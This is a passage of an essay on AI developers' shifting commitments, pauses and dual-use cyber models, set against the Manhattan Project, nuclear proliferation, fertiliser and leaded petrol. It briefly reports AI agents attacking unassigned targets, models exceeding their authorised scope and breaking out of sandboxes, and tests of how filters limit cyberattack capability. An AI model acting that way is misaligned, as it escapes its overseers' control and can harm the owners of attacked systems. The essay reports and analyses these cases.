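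OpenAI kept other protections, some at the insistence of state attorneys general. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and held a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, according to *Built to benefit everyone* by its chair, Taylor (2025). Under the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), directors deciding questions of safety and security must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. At least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of its safety committee, must stay off the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

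The safety committee can stop the release of a product. But Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Only a decision to block a release that the managers wanted would answer his objection.

Critics have paid more attention to a smaller change, the rewording of OpenAI's mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company had removed the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compared the wording year by year and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's purpose has changed, because its charter still refers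 to safe and beneficial AGI, and a company can care about safety without mentioning it in its mission statement. The removal of the profit cap matters more because it changed what people stood to gain.

Anthropic has taken on commitments faster. Its shares, sold at $83 each, began trading on 19 November 2026 at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that its filings list about $895.4 billion of committed purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The total equals about thirteen years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $16.96 billion.

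The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote, so their new public shareholders cannot outvote them. But a contract for computing power binds the company no matter who runs it. Groves and his colleagues feared for their reputations and worried about an angry Congress, whereas a frontier developer that stopped training models would still owe its suppliers and have much less income to pay them. Growing commitment is the step in the sequence that fits these companies best. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's promise on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He added that its stronger finances only made it more determined to do the right thing.

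### A race to the top

Amodei trained as a biologist and began working on AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up medical research. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he soon saw that the risks were serious too and wondered whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so it was a mistake to compare AI to a throw of the dice with fixed odds. If many groups can build powerful AI, it matters a great deal who builds it and how.

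This led him to the argument for founding Anthropic. A company that builds AI carefully can develop and publish safety techniques that others can adopt. Its good practices attract talented people, so competitors have to copy those practices to recruit. Its reports on risk help the public and legislators oversee the whole industry. The total danger is then smaller than if the company had never existed. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

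For example, when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies she turned down. After a few such conversations, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

There is some public evidence that one company's promise can lead another to match it. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, called this an excellent commitment by both companies, but said that neither was delivering the full access it had promised, partly because both had intellectual property to protect.

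The race to the top works better for a company in the lead, which has more influence over the others. But Amodei concedes the main difficulty, which is that being ahead "also accelerates the field". When Anthropic releases a stronger model, its competitors have a reason to hurry as well as a reason to be careful. Suppose its example led every competitor to adopt a test that caught half of all dangerous faults, while its products led to the most dangerous systems being built two years sooner. Whether the world was safer would depend on what people could have done with those two years.

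Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race too, and that the safety standard they are all being raised to is still woefully inadequate. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei admits that a company can raise others' standards to some extent without leading. If so, Anthropic could settle for second place and keep much of the benefit. Amodei would presumably reply that "some extent" is not enough. The dispute depends on whether Anthropic's racing does more to speed up its competitors or to raise their safety standards, and neither man quantifies either effect.

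Amodei's founding reason matters to the five-step sequence because it would be hard to tell if it had failed. American intelligence officers could go to Strasbourg to find out whether Germany was building a bomb, but nobody can compare the risks with those in a world without Anthropic. A founder could sincerely hold this belief through decades of product launches without meeting a fact that refuted it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replied that he saw no explanation of why Amodei believed Anthropic could build it safely, or why Amodei thought he would find out if it couldn't.

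OpenAI's discovery that donations would not be enough is therefore the only clear match for the step at which the original fact stops being true. It ruled out relying on donations alone but did not change the company's purpose. OpenAI still says it wants AGI to benefit everyone, and Amodei still wants cures for diseases. By contrast, a scientist who joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler ended up working on a bomb to use against Japan.

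### Promises withdrawn

AI companies have changed the limits they set on themselves more than they have changed their goals. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging to pause training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new one, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe.

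That may be right, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and anyone could have made the same argument then. In 2023, however, the company could still hope that other developers and governments would adopt similar limits. By 2026 few had, which would make the withdrawal a reasoned response. The withdrawal also means that the pledge now protects people least when the leading companies are closely matched and most tempted to cut corners.

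OpenAI has neither withdrawn its promise to help a safer rival nor acted on it. *Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) lists five principles but does not mention the promise. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promises to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but he does not explain what has become of its promise to help a rival.

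The promise in OpenAI's charter should have become relevant by now. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders spoke of the arrival of AGI when the company released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. Amodei estimates that the American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If OpenAI is close to AGI, Anthropic presumably is too, and well within the charter's two years. OpenAI can still reply that the clause applies only if the other project gets there first, and that it alone judges whether a competitor is value-aligned. In a close contest, these two conditions may never be met. Of all the changes in this section, this one looks most like drift, because the promise has lost its force without anyone announcing or defending a decision to drop it.

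In 2018, after thousands of its employees had protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google pledged not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika gave the reason openly, writing that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Removing the pledge changed what Google refuses to do, but not its founding purpose, which was never to keep AI out of weapons.

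The other companies have moved partway in the same direction on military work. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms but still banned using its services to develop weapons. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes Altman's April post as likely in part a response to the criticism that followed.

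These changes share a reason, which is competition between countries. OpenAI's founding statement of 2015 does not mention countries, but its statement of November 2026 called the most capable systems vital to nations' security and competitiveness. Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter.

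National rivalry thus corresponds to the fourth step, in which a new reason appears, but it has not replaced the older reasons, though it could later. A company that builds AI to cure diseases can in principle decide that it has gone far enough for now, but if its purpose is to stay ahead of China, it can stop only when China does.

### Objectors who know what the work is

The last step fits AI companies only in part. Groves kept most of the people building the bomb from knowing what they were making, and Rotblat's colleagues did not learn why he had left. By contrast, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he said publicly that he would not contribute to its race with OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and kept his job. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic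 was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

People at OpenAI gave similar warnings. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Dean Ball, who heads its work on strategic futures, called a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act".

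The objectors have both information and standing, and some of them run the research. Franck's committee could not get its objections in front of the secretary of war, but these people can post theirs online immediately. Still, an objection can be widely heard without having much effect. Coxon's departure did not stop the race he described, though within a week his former chief executive had published an essay calling for a slower pace.

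### Pauses and delays

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is the best example of a reasoned change of view in the companies' documents. He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period, he argued, could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

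He named two developments that had changed his mind. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He now thought an extra year or two would be worth having, because researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026. This conclusion was inconvenient for a company about to sell shares.

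The shift happened over the course of the year. In June, a day after OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, Anthropic said only that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that over the summer Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents that included unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5.

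OpenAI's pause in September went further, because it covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Late that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since said that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence of the company's purposes than that statement, because OpenAI had already paid for the training and gave up the income from the release.

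On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

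Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race this close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. By that measure, the company's six-week pause gave up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

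Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one. In October, Anthropic's prospectus described the delay as a risk to investors, but after the company went public, the same delay was presented as proof of responsible leadership. Two upgraded models came out on 9 November, in time for the share sale. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that the delay probably happened, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. It also mentions Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and so gave up much of a lead of several months. If that is accurate, it was a bigger sacrifice than the six-week delay.

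The delays are evidence against drift, and they came when the financial pressure to keep going was greatest. Anthropic slowed down more after it weakened its pledge to pause than it is known to have done before. However, the companies were deciding whether a particular model was safe enough to train or release. The Manhattan Project lacked a broader review, of whether to continue at all after the facts had changed.

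Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei said yes, then Anthropic would be building because it fears authoritarian rivals, and an agreement with China that both sides could verify would remove that reason. If he said no, his case would rest on the benefits and on his confidence in safety, and the company would keep building even if the race ended.

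## When the same invention helps and harms

Even a company whose purpose never changed could do great harm, because it cannot control how other people use its products. If "dual-use" means having both good and bad uses, the term covers nearly everything, including screwdrivers, which burglars can use. Regulating dual-use products therefore requires a narrower definition.

### Capacity or intention

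Arms-control specialists first used the term "dual-use" for civilian technologies that also had military applications. Many ethicists now define it by the contrast between benefit and harm. The philosopher Seumas Miller lists several definitions in *Concept of Dual Use*. He prefers one on which research or technology is dual-use if people can use it for both good and harm, where the harm involves weapons or is on a large scale. This definition depends on possible uses, so a study of a dangerous virus would count as dual-use even if nobody wanted to misuse the results.

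John Forge (2009) argues in *A Note on the Definition of “Dual Use”* that the category becomes unmanageably large if it includes everything with a possible bad use. He counts everyday objects that could go into an improvised weapon as dual-use only where there is a threat, which requires a group that intends to make and use such a weapon. An object's status can therefore change with time and place. Scissors are dual-use between the airport security check and the baggage claim, but not afterwards. Ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that bomb-makers also use, is dual-use wherever there are bomb-makers, and Australia and Saudi Arabia already regulate its supply.

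Forge's test keeps the list short, but applying it requires knowing what hostile people are planning. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* points out how hard that is when the item is a piece of scientific knowledge. Forge partly avoids the difficulty by using a looser standard for research, which counts as dual-use if there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design a weapon. He has good reason to treat research differently, because a government that fails to control the supply of a chemical this year can try again next year, but once people know how to make a weapon, that knowledge is permanent, and waiting for a threat to appear would be too late.

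### Fertiliser and explosives

Plants need nitrogen, but few can use the nitrogen that makes up most of the air. At the start of the twentieth century farmers supplied it with manure, certain crops and nitrate mined in Chile. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed that he could combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, the starting point for artificial fertiliser. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, had a factory making ammonia this way by 1913.

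Ammonia is also a starting point for explosives. When war broke out in 1914, the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, which German farmers and munitions factories both needed. Bosch promised the government that BASF would make up the shortage from ammonia, and it did. Without the process, Germany might have run short of explosives long before 1918.

Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that just under half of the people alive today depend on synthetic fertiliser. Its article *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed* reports several published estimates close to that. They are rough, because they compare the present population with the number that farms could have fed without synthetic fertiliser. But even if the true share were only a quarter, about two billion people would depend on it.

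Haber and Bosch could not have made fertiliser more available without doing the same for explosives, because both can be made from ammonia. The harmful use was foreseeable, since armies had been making explosives from Chilean nitrate for decades. By Miller's test, the process was dual-use from the day it worked. Even a regulator who fully understood this in 1909 could have allowed one use and forbidden the other only by controlling who bought the product.

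### Reactors and bombs

The same kind of plant can make fuel for a nuclear power station and material for a bomb, though the station itself cannot become a bomb. Most power reactors need uranium with a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium has, and a bomb needs a much higher share still. Most of the work of raising that share comes in the early stages, when there is the most unwanted material to remove, so a country that makes its own reactor fuel has already learned how to do the hardest part and built the machinery for it.

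Plutonium offers a second route. Reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium, and a country that can separate it from used fuel can use it in new fuel or a weapon. In both cases, a government can build the capacity for peaceful reasons and without breaking any rules, and a later government can then decide whether to make weapons.

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. It then built its own plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel, and in May 1974 it carried out its first nuclear test under the Rajasthan desert with plutonium from that reactor.

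The Indian government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and said that it had kept its promise. The claim had some precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear explosives for digging canals and reservoirs. Canada had warned India three years earlier that it would not accept this argument, and it now cut off nuclear cooperation. A definition based on intention would not have helped the Canadians much when they signed the agreement. They would have had to know what Indian officials meant to do with the reactor, and the officials themselves may not have decided.

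### Finding flaws in software

In 2022, drug discovery researchers showed that they could take an AI model built to avoid toxicity and make it seek toxicity instead. By 2026, computer security had become the area where frontier developers had to deal with dual use every day.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner does not want. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. Security teams look for vulnerabilities to repair them, and they often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Attackers do the same work up to that point. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic called cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for this reason.

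OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model with extra training for cybersecurity, on 5 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated as high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel of Linux, the operating system that much of the internet runs on. OpenAI reported its findings to the people who maintain the software and sent them proposed fixes. A criminal with the same results would have had hundreds of ways into other people's computers. OpenAI rates the model Critical, the highest danger level in its framework, and offers it only to customers it has approved.

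Anthropic divides access differently, offering the same underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but automatic filters block high-risk requests, and an older model answers requests to write an exploit. Organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser filters.

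Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested how much the filters matter. It gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. With the ordinary public filters, all 50 attempts stopped at the first prompt. With the filters for approved defenders, four succeeded. The filters for approved professional attackers, whom companies hire to test their defences, blocked nothing, and the model completed 34. The model had the same skill every time, so the public is relying on the filters and the vetting of applicants, not on any limit to what the model can do.

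Anthropic and OpenAI at first disagreed about who should have access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to about 40 large technology organisations. OpenAI replied in a post that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" (quoted in AFP, *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model*). Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Gold (2026) that such tools should not be reserved for the biggest companies (*OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels of government*). By the autumn the difference had narrowed. Anthropic expected many companies that do defensive work to qualify for its first tier, while OpenAI was withholding its strongest cyber model from most of its approved users.

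Both now judge a model by what it can do and a customer by what that customer probably intends. Anthropic asks whether applicants own the systems they want to test, or have a record of reporting flaws responsibly. It reviews applicants for its least restricted tier, which covers power grids and flight systems, together with the American government. Good vetting can keep out a stranger with no credentials. It is less use against a dishonest employee of an approved firm, or a thief who has stolen that employee's password, which is why both companies also monitor what approved users do. (The models themselves sometimes attack targets that nobody gave them, but no vetting of customers would prevent that.)

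### Easy nukes

Leo Szilard's bomb turned out to need a material that only governments could afford to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if Szilard had instead discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

He would have wanted to keep it secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and every explanation would have spread the secret further. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. Nobody could have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries in the world. Sooner or later, extortionists, fanatics and people who simply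 wanted to see what would happen would have begun destroying cities.

This could happen even if few people were wicked. If fifty million people could build a nuclear bomb and one in a million of them used one on a city, fifty cities would be destroyed. A weapon that is harder to make can also be as dangerous if it destroys more, and vice versa. Bostrom thinks civilisation might survive if a team of five needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, but probably not if the same effort produced a germ that killed billions.

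Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, and nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless the world drastically changes how it governs itself. States would need to be able to stop almost any individual from committing a forbidden act, or to cooperate far more reliably than they do now. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis unsettled, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

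One objection is that defence improves too. The people who invent new weapons also invent vaccines, locks and alarms, and most people would rather be safe than cause destruction. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned about the dangers of relying too heavily on governance to prevent it. This warning deserves weight because a state that could stop any forbidden act could also stop any political opposition.

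Bostrom allows for better defences, writing that a period of vulnerability ends when people can affordably prevent the technology from doing unacceptable damage. The disagreement is therefore about whether protection arrives in time, which varies by technology. There may never be protection against a nuclear bomb in the middle of a city. The objection to his account is much stronger for software, because a repair removes the flaw from every copy that installs it, and a program's owner can start looking for flaws before any attacker does.

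Firefox is an encouraging example. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with Anthropic's models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. His colleague Bobby Holley went further, in a remark Anthropic quotes on its product page *Defense at the pace threats now demand*: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." But Grinstead also said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results, and GPT-6 Cyber found its 81 flaws after several earlier models had searched the same browser. Serious flaws remain even in one of the most carefully checked programs in the world.

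Most software gets less attention than Firefox. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, yet in October Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not reduced risk sufficiently. Finding flaws had become easier than the work that follows, which starts with checking that the flaws are real. Volunteers who maintain free software and engineers who run water systems have long had too few people to do that work. Until they finish it, a better tool for finding flaws also helps attackers. But no software attack has come near Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so the evidence from 2026 shows a contest between attack and defence that falls well short of a black ball.

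### What makes harm difficult

The world has avoided nuclear weapons that almost anyone could build partly because most dangerous technologies are hard to use for harm. The materials may be scarce. A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and no non-state group is believed to have ever had such a weapon. The work may also take skills that people learn through practice and can't get from a manual. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Finally, others may detect the preparations. Enrichment plants are hard to hide from inspectors for long, and a shop can report a customer who buys a suspiciously large amount of fertiliser.

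Software doesn't depend on a scarce material the way nuclear weapons depend on plutonium. Anyone can copy a program almost for free, and an attack needs only a computer and a connection. Scarcity does limit who can train a frontier model, because training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, but it does little to limit who can use the model afterwards.

Lack of skill has long been the main obstacle to serious cyberattacks, and AI is reducing that obstacle. In November, a model tested in a mock power plant found two unknown flaws in software for protecting electrical equipment, though its testers had told it almost nothing about the plant. Rob T. Lee, whose company Dragos ran the exercise, warned that the minimum skill needed to scout a target was falling, according to Enter.co's *GPT-6 Cyber*. Attackers who cannot write an exploit may soon be able to get one by asking an AI model.

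The remaining option is detection, which works as long as the model runs on computers that its developer can monitor. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reported that business customers must keep their prompts and the answers from Anthropic's strongest models for 30 days, so that software can search them for signs of an attack. Customers disliked handing over their data, and under a system that Anthropic introduced in November, they can store it themselves. Anthropic receives an alert but cannot read the exchange that triggered it. OpenAI is testing an arrangement that would hide prompts from the company even while its model answers them. Both approaches protect honest customers' secrets but leave the developer knowing less about dishonest customers.

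A developer can't monitor a model that someone else runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and use it in private. No one can withdraw the model once its weights are public, as with the dangerous knowledge Forge describes. Anthropic says that other developers also train models on Claude's answers on an industrial scale, which can reproduce its skills without its safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports complaints from some security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue, the defenders' tier of OpenAI's access programme, leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use models without safeguards.

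Restricting access therefore gives defenders time, and in April Anthropic described its limits on Mythos as a head start for them. The head start may be short, because Chinese models are rarely more than a year behind by Dario Amodei's estimate, and Chinese companies release many of them with open weights. In that time the owners of hospitals, banks and water systems would have to install the repairs, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can do for them.

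## Pollution: harm ignored and harm discovered late

Pollution does harm even when people use a technology as intended, whereas a dual-use technology does harm when somebody misuses it. Motorists who burned leaded petrol in the normal way put lead into the air. Even a refrigerator that worked perfectly for twenty years contained a gas that would damage the ozone layer once it leaked. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), developed both the fuel and the refrigerant.

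*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a medical review, treats leaded petrol and CFCs as the same error, with society adopting a promising technology without considering its consequences. But the two cases differ in what people could have known. Scientists told Midgley that lead would poison people before GM sold any leaded petrol, whereas nobody knew enough to warn him about CFCs when he developed them a few years later.

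### A poison everyone had heard of

An engine knocks when its fuel ignites too early, which wastes power and damages the engine, as Sutton explains in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*. From 1916 Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, looked for a petrol additive that would prevent knocking. In December 1921 their laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound, to a gallon of petrol prevented it and cost a penny.

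People had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous. *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* (Kovarik, 2005) uses company archives to reconstruct the warnings GM received before it began selling leaded gasoline. Scientists at Harvard, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote to warn Midgley and Kettering, as did Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The United States Public Health Service asked whether it might be a serious menace to public health. Midgley replied in December 1922 that the company had considered the problem very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

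Leaded petrol first went on sale at a filling station in February 1923. Midgley was in bed with lead poisoning at the time, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gas Was a Known Poison the Day It Was Invented*. A month later he calculated that the company could take a fifth of the petrol market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Irénée du Pont's family chemical company part-owned GM and made the additive. He wanted his staff to treat the work like a war order, because "every day saved means one day advantage over possible competition".

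The rush to produce tetraethyl lead killed workers. At the early plants, they opened the reaction vessels between batches and handled half-molten lead with shovels and boots. Seven had died at two sites by the autumn of 1924, and hardly anyone outside the companies connected the deaths. Then, in late October, men at a new Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent, and their colleagues had to put some of them in straitjackets. At least five died, and some published counts are as high as seven. Workers already called the product "loony gas" and the Du Pont plant the "house of butterflies", because poisoned men hallucinated winged insects and tried to snatch them from the air.

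Midgley told reporters that the victims had been careless. To show that the additive was harmless in small amounts, he poured it over his hands and held a bottle under his nose for a minute. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales anyway.

### No alternative

The Surgeon General, head of the Public Health Service, called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. More than 100 people from industry and public health came. Frank Howard of Standard Oil said that civilisation depended on oil and motors, and that the industry could not give up what had come to it "like a gift from heaven" because of a possible hazard. Kettering said that other substances could stop engine knock, but not in the large volume of ordinary fuel.

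Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician who had found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning among workers in Illinois, told Kettering in the hallway that there were thousands of better things to put in petrol. He offered her twice her salary if she could name one. Kettering already knew of several. In 1922 he had approved a paper in which Midgley wrote that engineers had known for some time that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking. A week before the conference, the Commerce Department had reported that about two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol blends. Four months after the conference, Howard wrote to Kettering that blends with benzene resisted knocking at least as well as leaded petrol.

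The organisers had planned to hear from people who claimed to have found safer additives, and expected to need four or five days. At the last minute they decided that such claims were outside the conference's scope, and closed it after one day.

GM preferred lead to alcohol because it could neither patent alcohol nor control its production, according to the journalist James Lincoln Kitman, cited in Smithsonian magazine. Kovarik found another reason in a legal history that Du Pont commissioned in 1936. GM had expected American oil to run out in about 25 years, and it wanted lead to make high-compression engines possible because those engines could later switch to alcohol. Then drillers found new oilfields, and GM no longer needed to prepare for another fuel. By that time lead was profitable, and profit replaced the original reason for using it, which is a small example of purpose drift.

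### Who did the research

The Surgeon General appointed six medical experts, who reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol. They had studied a small number of garage and filling-station workers for a few months, at a time when few cars used the fuel. They acknowledged these limits and warned that wider use might create a greater hazard and that longer exposure might lead to chronic disease, so they wrote that the investigation must not lapse.

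One member, Reid Hunt of Harvard, had estimated how much lead traffic would put into the air. He relied on a test by the Ethyl Corporation, the joint venture that sold the additive, in which 70% of the lead appeared to stay in the engine. The test engine had run for only 1,000 hours, and an engine cannot store lead indefinitely. When government scientists measured city air in 1961, they found more than 100 times the amount Hunt had expected. Kovarik calls the miscalculation deliberate on the grounds that Ethyl's chemist must have understood the flaw, which is plausible but remains an inference.

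The independent investigation lapsed for about forty years. Robert Kehoe, the medical director of Ethyl, did most of the research in that period. He was also a professor at the University of Cincinnati and director of a laboratory named after Kettering. Kehoe taught that lead in the body was natural, that people excreted it about as fast as they absorbed it, and that it did no harm below a certain concentration. To find that concentration, he had volunteers eat or breathe measured doses of lead for months or years. He put it at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults, and doctors used his figure until 1980.

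Kehoe could reach these conclusions without falsifying anything, because the people he regarded as normal had grown up surrounded by industrial lead and he could not learn the natural level from their blood. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives an estimate of 0.016 micrograms for preindustrial people, which makes Kehoe's safe limit about 5,000 times the natural level. A second laboratory with different sponsors might have caught the mistake. A Public Health Service official remarked that it was extremely unusual in medicine for a single small group to do all the research on a subject.

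Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the lead pollution while trying to calculate the age of the earth from the lead that uranium leaves behind as it decays. His samples kept picking up lead from the air, the water, his clothes and his own hair, and he had to develop much stricter methods to keep it out. In 1965 he published an estimate that the air of the northern hemisphere contained 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it.

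Oil-industry members of a board that advised the institute pressed Patterson's dean to dismiss him, and he lost his research funding. But he found other support, and cores of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment confirmed that recent layers held far more lead than those from before the industrial revolution. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman collected milk teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren and found that those with more lead in their teeth did worse at school, even after he allowed for social class.

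American refiners gave up lead only partly for health reasons. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut other exhaust gases by 90%, and GM preferred to do this with the catalytic converter, which lead ruins. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer earned anything from the additive. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a limit on health grounds in 1972, it had trouble finding scientists who would support it in public, as *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* records. Ethyl sued over the rules that followed and won in 1974, but the full court of appeals reversed the decision two years later, holding that the law was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm.

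The average level of lead in young American children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Algeria was the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars. Its filling stations stopped in July 2021, 98 years after leaded petrol first went on sale, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021).

### 824 million IQ points

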